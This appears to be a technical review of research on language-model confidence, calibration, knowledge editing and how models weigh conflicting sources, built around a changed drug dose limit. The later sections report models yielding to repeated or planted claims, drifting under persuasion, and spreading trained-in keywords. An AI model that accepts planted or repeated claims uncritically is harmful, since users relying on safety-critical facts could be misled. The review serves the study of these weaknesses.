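ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

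Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. The model's error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average of (p − z)², where p is the confidence in an answer and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

A second model gets the same 71 answers right but gives a confidence of 71% every time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is slightly better than the first model's, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Detecting this requires a measure of ranking, such as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

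| | First model | 71% for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.218 | 0.206 |
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.50 |

All three measures are averages over a set of questions, so a model can score well on them while failing on the cases that matter most. For example, a model could be right about 98% of all dose limits, and 98% confident in each, while being wrong about every limit that changed last month.

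### What a model reports and what its activations contain

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. On factual questions, the confidence they gave before answering had an average AUC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance), both for two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and for five open ones. Confidence was usually more accurate after the answer, but the improvement was generally modest and took more than twice as much computation.

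In the open models, probes did better than stated confidence. On factual questions, a probe that read the model's activations before the model answered had an AUC 0.11 higher and a calibration error 0.18 lower. The activations therefore contain information about likely errors that the model's stated confidence does not reflect.

Kale then tried to get the benefit of confidence measured after answering without having to generate the answer. The method, future confidence distillation, first trains a probe to predict correctness from activations after the answer. It then trains a second predictor to reproduce that probe's output from activations before the answer. In use, the system needs only the second predictor.

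| AUC | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

These averages imply that distillation recovers 53% to 72% of the gap. Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps from calculating each model's share first and then averaging the shares. The distilled predictor also beat an ordinary probe when both had only 25 training examples, but its teacher had learned from the full training set, so the distilled predictor benefited indirectly from many more marked answers.

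A confidence estimate made before answering is useful to a system with external memory, which has to decide whether to search for a record or open the regulator's page. But a predictor trained in one domain did much worse in another, for example when it was trained on factual questions and tested on mathematics. A hospital would probably need a predictor trained on medical questions.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

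A developer can also train the network itself to estimate its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and kept some topics out of training. The models had to estimate their accuracy before answering and without writing out any reasoning.

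The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. But the models wrote their confidence as a number before training, while afterward it was read from a probe that the researchers had trained together with a low-rank adapter. Kale's results suggest that a probe would have raised the correlation even with the rest of the network unchanged, so not all of the rise can count as an improvement in the model's self-knowledge.

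Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was measuring. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave the correct option, and compared it with output consistency, 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's answers and M is the number of options. Suppose the options for the drug's limit are 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg, and a model gives 40 mg a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, but if the right answer is now 20 mg, its accuracy is 0.01.

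Whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the question. On arithmetic, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, such as ophthalmology, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was often very confident when it consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its real accuracy was lower on many questions.

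The difference seems to come from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions, not from the subject. The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training ones, whereas the medical ones came from separate specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency too. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the nearest training examples, the more confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

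Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns two skills. One is detecting how concentrated its own answers are, which works for any question and appears early in training. The other resembles what an outside observer might learn from watching the model, such as that it is good at multiplication and bad at long division. This second skill works only for familiar kinds of question. Neither skill lets the model detect an unfamiliar error that it makes consistently, and Yax and colleagues think such errors may be undetectable from inside the model.

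This is a serious problem for the drug claim, because a model that learned the 40 mg limit from thousands of pages answers just as consistently after the limit changes as before. A system that resists corrections when the model's confidence is high would resist the update to the new limit, even if that confidence had looked excellent on a benchmark.

The experiment covers only small models that answer without reasoning, so larger models that reason first might do better. It also doesn't show what happens after the model is updated. The adapter learned how accurate one fixed version of the model was, so its predictions might not change when the model's knowledge does.

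### Confidence when knowledge changes between checkpoints

Wang and colleagues tested that directly. They use the term persistent calibration for confidence estimates that stay accurate as a model's knowledge changes, without anyone supplying newly marked answers each time. They used checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during pretraining, from Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Marin (8 billion).

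The researchers compared self-consistency with low-rank adapters trained to make a model state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained one adapter only on early checkpoints and tested it on later ones. For the smaller Olmo model, the early checkpoints came from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining, and the later ones from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. They trained another adapter on the later checkpoints themselves, to show what direct training could achieve. The questions came from two trivia sets, TriviaQA and Jeopardy, with separate questions for training and testing.

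An ordinary test would have been too easy, because checkpoints of the same model mostly know the same facts. Wang and colleagues showed this by reusing an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for the later checkpoints. The reused confidence scores couldn't reflect anything the model had learned since, but they still had an AUC above 0.8.

The researchers therefore built contrast sets from questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. Between 40% and 100% of pretraining, the smaller Olmo model went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions and from right to wrong on 226. An estimator based only on how difficult a question looks gives both checkpoints the same confidence, so it can't do better than chance, which is 0.5, and the reused numbers scored exactly that.

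Selecting questions in this way also changes what the right confidence is. If two checkpoints are each 80% confident, and exactly one of them is right, each now has a 50% chance. Wang and colleagues adjust the first checkpoint's confidence to

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two original values. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the first checkpoint's chance of being the right one is 86%. The formula treats the two answers' errors as independent, which is doubtful for two versions of one model, but a formula fitted to the data gave similar results.

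One of their scores avoids the adjustment because it depends only on which checkpoint was more confident. The table converts this score into the percentage of cases in which the more confident checkpoint had the right answer. Knowledge gained and knowledge lost count equally, so an estimator gets no credit for assuming that later checkpoints are better. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Olmo 7B, TriviaQA | Olmo 7B, Jeopardy | Marin 8B, TriviaQA | Marin 8B, Jeopardy | Olmo 32B, TriviaQA | Olmo 32B, Jeopardy |
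|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 65 | 67 | 63 | 67 | 68 | 66 |
| Adapter trained on early checkpoints | 67 | 74 | 61 | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| Adapter trained on the tested checkpoints | 69 | 75 | 67 | 73 | 69 | 74 |

Confidence follows changes in knowledge only weakly. Even the adapter trained on the tested checkpoints gave more confidence to the checkpoint that was wrong in at least a quarter of cases. Ordinary tests can also hide differences between methods. For Marin on all Jeopardy questions, self-consistency had an AUC of 0.886, almost the same as the directly trained adapter's 0.890. On the contrast sets, self-consistency had an AUC of 0.760 and the adapter 0.825.

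Training one adapter on several checkpoints helped some models much more than others. On TriviaQA, using several early checkpoints instead of one raised Marin's AUC on the contrast sets from 0.642 to 0.806. The larger Olmo model's AUC rose only from 0.673 to 0.688, and the smaller one's didn't improve. When adapters were trained on the same checkpoints they were tested on, one shared adapter beat separate adapters for each checkpoint by 0.003 to 0.017. More training data explained part of this gain, but exposure to several versions of the weights seemed to matter more.

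Many different ways of estimating confidence can work equally well on one checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues think this is why so few carry over to others. They were able to train an adapter to fail on the next checkpoint without making it worse on the first. Adapters carry over better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones, which is encouraging because a deployed system needs its adapter to keep working as the model is updated. An adapter trained at 10% of pretraining had an AUC of 0.870 on the finished smaller Olmo model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model. On the 10% checkpoint, the first adapter scored 0.860 and the second only 0.671.

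Asking a different model to judge the answers doesn't reliably solve the problem. The judge matched the directly trained adapter for the smaller Olmo model but did worse for the other two models, where the judge itself less often answered the contrast questions correctly.

The results from Wang and colleagues have two limits that matter for a medical system. When they moved their adapters from trivia to biomedical questions, performance fell to a similarly low level whichever checkpoints the adapters had trained on. The checkpoints were also too far apart to show whether confidence would respond to a single fact from a user. The smaller Olmo model was trained on about 600 billion tokens between 40% and 50% of its pretraining.

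### Confidence after an edit

Edits are closer to that case. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, compared token probability with accuracy before and after edits to ten models. They made the edits with ROME, MEND (which uses a small trained network to adjust the weights) and IKE (which only puts the new fact in the prompt). They averaged confidence minus accuracy instead of the absolute gap, so a negative score meant underconfidence.

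After ROME and IKE edits, most models were more underconfident than before on reworded questions. MEND's effect was less predictable, and its edits sometimes failed, so Hasegawa and colleagues link the underconfidence to successful editing. They suggest this happens because an edit only needs to make the new answer more likely than any other. If 100 edits each raise the new answer's probability to 0.6, the model may give all 100 new answers while being only 60% confident in each. Training on human ratings tends to make models overconfident, and in some edited models this partly offset the underconfidence from editing.

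Wang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that changing a model's knowledge can disrupt its confidence. But the new answers were false, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen, and Hasegawa and colleagues counted them as correct because the edits were meant to produce them. In ordinary use, low confidence in a false answer isn't a fault. Low confidence would be a problem if the regulator's new 20 mg limit were edited into the weights. A system that accepts corrections more easily when the model is unsure might then let the next mistaken user change the limit back to 40 mg.

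Edits can also affect confidence about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row to a model and tested how well its confidence separated right from wrong decisions about whether to believe a document. With carefully tuned LoRA edits, the model's score on a general exam stayed the same, but a measure of errors among its more confident decisions worsened by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for random changes of the same size. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. On a second model, the effect varied more than threefold with the order of the edits but was always much larger than that of random changes.

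### Two beliefs with the same confidence

Suppose confidence survived every update and was perfectly calibrated. It would still lack something that a system needs when new evidence arrives.

A model could be 90% confident in each of two drugs' dose limits, with the first supported by thousands of documents, many of them independent, and the second by a single message from a pharmacist. If the pharmacist then writes that she misread the label, the model should return to whatever it believed about the second drug before her first message. If the author of one of the documents admits the same mistake, the model's confidence in the first limit should hardly change.

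The difference appears with only some kinds of contrary evidence. If a new, independent source of known reliability contradicts the model, the updated odds depend only on the current probability and the report's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1/9 would lower both beliefs from 90% to 50%. Support matters when the evidence undermines a previous source or when the system is estimating a rate, as in the earlier examples of the hospital account and the drug database.

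None of the four estimates separates the two drug beliefs. Token probability and stated confidence each produce one number per belief, ideally 90% for both beliefs. Semantic entropy would be the same for both if the spread of answers were the same. A probe could in principle learn to predict the number of independent sources behind an answer, but Kale and Yax and colleagues trained theirs to predict correctness.

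Complete agreement between samples doesn't show that a belief is well supported either. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) took 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then showed the model conflicting answers from other AI agents. The model's accuracy fell to 33.8%.

Some measures of confidence respond to evidence placed in the context. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), stated confidence and agreement between samples rose when the evidence was more reliable, while token probability did not. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained a model's confidence to match its success rate as they varied the evidence it was given. The result depended on which pieces of evidence were present as well as how many. Confidence trained this way would help a system decide whether it had enough documents to answer, but it doesn't measure how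 many sources supported a fact in pretraining.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) comes closest to measuring support itself. It gave nine open models the same 16 new observations after different records of earlier observations, and measured how far their answers moved. When the models could reread the record, they could take account of how much evidence an answer rested on, but they didn't carry that information forward with the answer. Another test changed a model's internal activity to install the answer that a record would have produced. In two models with 8 billion weights, the 16 observations undid the installed answer, but a neutral passage of the same length did not.

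Pretrained knowledge may behave differently. Gottesman and colleagues found that the facts hardest to override were those that appeared most often in a model's training data, but that resistance reflects frequency, not the number of independent sources.

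## Do models weigh a new claim by its evidence and source?

Suppose a model that learned the 40 mg limit in training reads in its context that the limit is now 20 mg. However good its confidence estimates are, it can respond badly in three ways. It can accept the claim from an unreliable source, keep its old answer despite good evidence, or accept the new limit but still give advice based on the old one.

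Early experiments mainly tested which side models took in such conflicts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) summarises several. Xie and colleagues found that models prefer texts that agree with what they learned in training and tend to follow the majority when texts disagree. Wan and colleagues studied which texts models find convincing, looking at relevance and style but not at who wrote them. ClashEval, a 2024 test by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, varied how far a claim was from the truth. More recent tests also vary the source.

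### Reliable sources and popular ones

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The newest model was GPT-5. They then told each model that a named news site had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites differed in popularity and in a reliability score that combined several rating systems.

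A model that weighs sources should change its answer more when a claim comes from a reliable site. When two sites made the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The size of the change correlated 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that led away from the truth, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its right answers when it saw a wrong figure, but its correlation with reliability was 0.032, compared with 0.026 for GPT-3.5.

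The problem is partly that models judge reliability imperfectly and partly that they don't use the judgements they can make. When a prompt asked the models to rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real scores. The changes in their answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only 0.09 with the real scores. Another prompt told the models to combine their earlier answer with the new claim in proportion to the source's reliability, as a Bayesian would. This also made them more sensitive to reliability, but they gave up right answers more often.

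To judge a claim by the name of the news site it came from, a model has to recall the site's reputation. The system could supply the source's track record instead. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), other research has shown that models can base their trust on a source's history when that history is in the context. An external memory could therefore add a line to each claim, such as "staff have checked three earlier statements from this account, and all were correct".

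### Experts, majorities and stated reliability

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* tested how models respond when the prompt describes a source's reliability in words. Four models answered multiple-choice questions, then saw each question again with a sentence attributing one wrong option to someone. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that changed to that wrong option.

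| | "A subject expert" | "Most people" | Source right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 66.0 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 37.0 | 20.4 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Switching answers is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a question has ten options, a model is 90% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 90% of the time names a different one. If both spread their errors evenly over the other options, the two answers are equally likely. If the source is right only half the time, the model's answer is nine times as likely as the source's. So a model that weighs evidence should respond very differently to the sources in the last three columns. Gemma did, and Claude did to some extent. Qwen followed all three about equally often, and GPT-5.4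 resisted all three about equally. Without a cue, GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so it probably should have followed the 90% source more often.

Deferring to experts can be a good policy. The models answered correctly 49.9% of the time with a neutral extra sentence, 30.0% with a wrong answer attributed to "a subject expert", and 84.9% with a right one. These figures imply that the expert label helps on balance if the people given it are right more than about 36% of the time, assuming nobody has faked the label. The models also had little chance to examine the claim, because they had to answer with a single letter, mostly without extended reasoning.

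### Repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on invented people, buildings and events, so the models had no pretrained knowledge of them. Each model was given two tables about the same subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each table named a fictional source. On average, government agencies influenced the models most, followed by newspapers, and then by private individuals and social media users. This ranking is a sensible starting point for weighing conflicting claims about a dose limit.

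Repetition reversed the ranking. The next table compares three ways of strengthening a social media claim that conflicts with a government source. The right-hand column shows the average percentage-point change in the models' preference.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |

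All 13 models came to prefer the social media claim in the first and third cases but kept to the government's version in the second. By the Bayesian calculation, a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, while a second independent user adds the same amount whether or not the two appear in the same table. The models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to the number of people making the claim. If a search returned the same planted dose twice, these models might prefer it to the dose on the regulator's label.

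Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. They then trained a small Gemma model by distillation. The teacher's prompt contained each claim once, and they trained the student to give the same answers when one claim appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78 to 79%, including for kinds of source that weren't in the training data. In one comparison, though, the model's original preference for the government source also fell by more than a quarter.

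### Impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models faulty evidence. Each model estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, after reading a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about it. One source described a study of 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, but with that many customers it should be about four points wide.

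When asked to review the statistics in this kind of claim on its own, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but in the chat they mostly accepted the claim. Pradhan and Goley measured how far an estimate moved from the other sources' average (0) to the dissenting source's figure (1). Across three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates moved 0.67 of the way with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. GPT-5.4's moved 0.48 and 0.58. These results include a marketing scenario whose error the models rarely caught even in isolation. But in the customer scenario, where the error was easy to detect, Opus questioned the interval in its reasoning only 15% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the source anyway.

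A prompt that listed the exact errors to check lowered Opus's figures to 0.28 for impossible statistics and 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produced only blanket scepticism. This conclusion seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose figure fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. A more serious limit is that operators usually can't list the errors in advance.

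Models' tendency to accept too much is the biggest problem for the third view, which relies on the model to discount bad sources. The tested models had already learned from vast numbers of good and bad documents, yet they gave reliable news sites hardly more weight than unreliable ones. Supporters of the view can reply that these tests concern text in the context. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a preference for reliable sources in what models learned from training, and the two abilities may differ.

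### Comparing models with Bayesian norms

*From Evidence to Belief* (NAACL 2025) tested whether a model's confidence changes in the directions Bayesian epistemology requires. Supporting evidence should raise the probability of a claim, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions on science, trivia and arithmetic, with and without different kinds of evidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, in percent.

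| Evidence in the context | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| A correct explanation | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| About half of that explanation | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| The correct explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| The right answer from a guess or vague memory | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| An explanation for a different question | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| An explanation with false sentences | 87.5 | 67.5 |

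GPT-4o followed the norm for supporting evidence but not for irrelevant evidence, since its confidence fell by six points when it read about something else. Text from a completely different field affected the models less. Adding contradictions to a correct explanation made almost no difference, perhaps because the explanation agreed with what the model had learned in training. GPT-3.5 did much worse on arithmetic, where false reasoning raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

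The study is a loose test of Bayesian updating. The norms apply to the probability of one fixed claim, but the table averages the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a model goes from 90% sure that the limit is 40 mg to 90% sure that it is 20 mg, it has changed its view completely, but its average confidence is the same. A stricter test would measure the probability the model gives to the 20 mg limit before and after it sees a report of known reliability, and compare the change with the likelihood ratio.

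### Answers that new evidence doesn't move

Some models instead give new evidence too little weight. *When Do LLMs Listen?* (Ghanbari and Dividino, 2026) added statements from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to multiple-choice questions. Some statements supported the model's first choice, some supported another option and some were irrelevant. The model largely ignored new evidence when it strongly preferred one answer, but switched more easily when several answers had similar probabilities. When its predictions were spread widely, an option could gain probability but rarely overtook the first choice.

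A model should change a confident belief only when the evidence against it is strong. Suppose a model gives 40 mg a probability of 99% and 20 mg the other 1%. If the hospital pharmacist in the earlier example reports 20 mg, and that report has a likelihood ratio of 900, the probability of 40 mg should fall to about 10%. Accepting too little new information most weakens the case for keeping that information outside the weights, because a stored record helps only if the model accepts it.

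Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, offer a way to control this balance without training. Their method, CK-PLUG, computes the probabilities of the next token x twice, once from the question q alone and once with the retrieved text c as well. It then compares the entropies:

CG = H(p(x|q)) − H(p(x|c,q))

CG stands for confidence gain. If it is negative, the text has made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict. It then gives each of the leading candidate tokens a new score,

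α log p(x|q) + (1 − α) log [p(x|c,q) / p(x|q)]

and turns the scores back into probabilities. The first term represents what the model learned in training, and the second represents what the text added. The user sets α between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model gives "40" a probability of 0.8 and "20" a probability of 0.2 without the text, and gives each 0.5 with it. The entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit, so CG is −0.28 and the method takes effect. The probability of "40" then returns to 0.8 with α = 1, stays at 0.5 with α = 0.5, and falls to 0.2 with α = 0. In tests with deliberately false texts, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) gave its trained answer in 43.5% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the text's. CK-PLUG could lower this share to 9.9% or raise it to 71.9%.

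The formula detects hesitation more reliably than conflict, so it can miss a false text that persuades the model. If such a text leads the model to give "20" a probability of 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. CG is then positive, so CK-PLUG leaves the answer alone, even though the text has reversed it.

CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, by dividing the entropy with the text by the sum of the entropies with and without it. In the first example, α would be 0.58 and "40" would have a probability of about 56%. Bi and colleagues report consistent improvements from this mode on six kinds of task. But it favours whichever prediction the model is more confident in, and a model can be very confident in a limit that changed after its training. Neither mode takes the source into account. An operator could set a low α for the regulator's website and a high one for an anonymous remark, if another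 part of the system had identified them correctly.

### Revision and drift

A model also has to decide whether new information should change a conclusion it has already reached. If it has told a doctor that 30 mg is safe, it should withdraw this when it learns that the limit has been halved, but not when it learns that the tablets have a new colour. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduces Belief-R, a test that includes both cases where a model should change its earlier conclusion and cases where it should keep it. If every case required a change, a model could score well by always changing its conclusion.

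Conversation can change a model's answers even when nobody has discovered a new fact. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate or read about the topic, and then asked again. Models from different companies debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In another condition, one model tried to persuade the other for ten rounds. In the reading condition, models read up to 80,000 words from political writers and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often, in percent, the models changed their stated position.

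| | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5 changed these choices in 40.6% of cases and Claude in 40.0%, so Claude's actions shifted more than its stated positions did. In the persuasion tests, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, but tool choices kept changing as the conversation continued.

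These are moral and political positions, and a good argument can be a reason to change one. The results don't show that a model would as easily give up what it learned about a drug's dose. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision caused by new evidence from drift without any. That distinction would help here, but the paper applies it to how models track their users' beliefs.

Drift is another way for a model to accept too much, and it most harms slow consolidation. The Sleep method could copy a position that the model adopted under pressure into the slower weights. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing the model's answers at the start and end of a conversation, and consolidating a change only if a log records the evidence that came in between.

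### Using a new fact in several steps of reasoning

Even a model that accepts a correct fact may not use it to solve a problem that depends on it. Feng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) with TRACK, a set of 1,500 problems. A third are questions about chains of recent facts, such as the birthplace of the current British prime minister's spouse. The rest involve programming with up-to-date software libraries or solving multi-step mathematics problems. On average, a problem requires about four or five separate facts or steps.

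The researchers asked a model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as unknown if the right answer wasn't the most common one. They then gave the model the facts it lacked. To pass, it had to reach the right answer with reasoning that included every required fact, which excludes right answers reached by luck, such as naming the right town because a former prime minister's spouse was also born there. The table shows the percentage of problems passed before and after the model received the missing facts.

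| | Recent facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini used new facts well when they had to follow a chain of them, but gained almost nothing from them in programming. Feng and colleagues emphasise that correct facts can even make performance worse, but the declines in this table are well within the margins of error. Models can also accept the facts and still fail. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, included all the required facts in 77.0% of its programming solutions, but only 40.6% of its solutions both included them and worked.

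The strict score can also be misleading. When the smallest Qwen model was given the missing facts and allowed to think for longer, its share of right answers in mathematics rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. But the share of its solutions that included every fact fell from 64.0% to 19.3%, so its pass rate dropped sharply. The score probably depends partly on how much of its working a model writes out.

Irrelevant facts made the task harder for some models. When the context contained the missing facts for all 500 questions in a category, the smallest Qwen model's score on recent facts dropped from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8%. An external memory for a smaller model would therefore need to select its records carefully, but selection can also fail. The 8-billion-weight Qwen model scored 10.6% with a system that split each question into parts and looked up a stored fact for each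 part.

The same model scored 10.4% after fine-tuning on the missing facts and 77.7% with the facts in its context. Feng and colleagues didn't test ROME or the other specialised editing methods, but EtCon's edited model also struggled with two-step questions. Accepting a claim without its consequences is therefore worst for direct editing, because its supporters would expect an edit to beat a stored record on indirect questions.

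## What does one new claim do to the rest of the weights?

Training a model on a new claim may leave some answers that depend on the claim unchanged, while changing others that have nothing to do with it. For example, after learning that the limit for a drug is now 20 mg, a model could still approve 30 mg of it, and also start giving 20 mg as the limit for drugs whose limits haven't changed.

### A colour that spread to sand and water

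Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this kind of spread in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They are not the team that built the notebook and student networks described earlier. They trained models on one odd text at a time, then checked whether a keyword from the text appeared where it didn't belong. One text about hurricanes claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

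Their data set, Outlandish, has 1,320 texts, nearly all written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The texts use 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories, which range from plain facts through dull stories, fantasies and falsehoods to shuffled words. The keyword comes in the last sentence, so the researchers could measure the probability the model assigned to it given all the text before it.

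Each text had its own training run. While a model trained on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia pages, the text took the place of one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The researchers then gave the model openings on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated a priming score:

S_prime = average over openings T of [P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T)]

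If the probability of "vermilion" after that opening rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100, but the model would still rarely write the word. So a high score doesn't always mean many wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also let a model write freely, and found that texts with higher scores made the keyword appear more often.

They compared eight properties of each text, including its length, its reading difficulty and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability of the keyword in its context before training. Learning a text caused priming when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families and for both kinds of training. Dividing by small numbers doesn't explain the pattern, because texts with the same keyword share the same test openings and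 so have the same starting probabilities.

Priming was much weaker for openings on other themes. Priming took very little training to produce. Even when the model saw the text only once every 20 batches, the pattern was clear after three presentations.

In the earlier two-token example, the model gave "20" a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is at this threshold. Training on the new limit might therefore affect the doses of other drugs. But Sun and colleagues tested colours, places, jobs and foods, and the threshold for numbers could be different. A more serious problem is that the keyword's probability measures only how unexpected the keyword is, so a genuine notice and a forged one with the same wording would carry the same risk.

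### Why surprising words spread

The cross-entropy gradient explains only part of this, because the initial gradient towards an unexpected token is almost the same whether the token's probability is 0.001 or 0.01. The total rise in log-odds needed to make the token likely varies more. To reach a probability of 50%, a token that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs a rise of 11.5, while one that starts at 1 in 10 needs only 2.2. The larger weight changes needed for a bigger rise could affect more of the model's other answers.

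Sun and colleagues tested this idea over the first five training steps. The texts PaLM 2 memorised more strongly also caused more priming, but this was not true of Llama or Gemma. The explanation is therefore at best incomplete, and the researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when each text was in the model's context instead of its training data, although still visible for some keywords. This is evidence for keeping new claims outside the weights, since a model that has the text about vermilion and joy in its context is less likely to call sand vermilion than one trained on it.

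### Two remedies for priming

One remedy is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising, which Sun and colleagues call the "stepping-stone" strategy. In their example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion is rewritten to describe them as bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow before naming the colour. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original claim. Some of the drop might have occurred on any second run because the researchers picked the worst cases, but ordinary rewrites and added consequences reduced priming less.

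A developer might write that the regulator has halved the drug's old limit of 40 mg, so the new limit is 20 mg. The earlier words make "20" easy for the model to predict, but a forger could write the same sentence.

The other remedy, which the researchers found by accident, changes the update. Developers who want a smaller update usually keep the largest weight changes and discard the rest. When Sun and colleagues kept only the top 15%, the model retained both the new text and the priming. When they kept the next 15% instead, priming fell. They then discarded the largest 8% and kept the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Discarding only 4% had little effect in PaLM 2.

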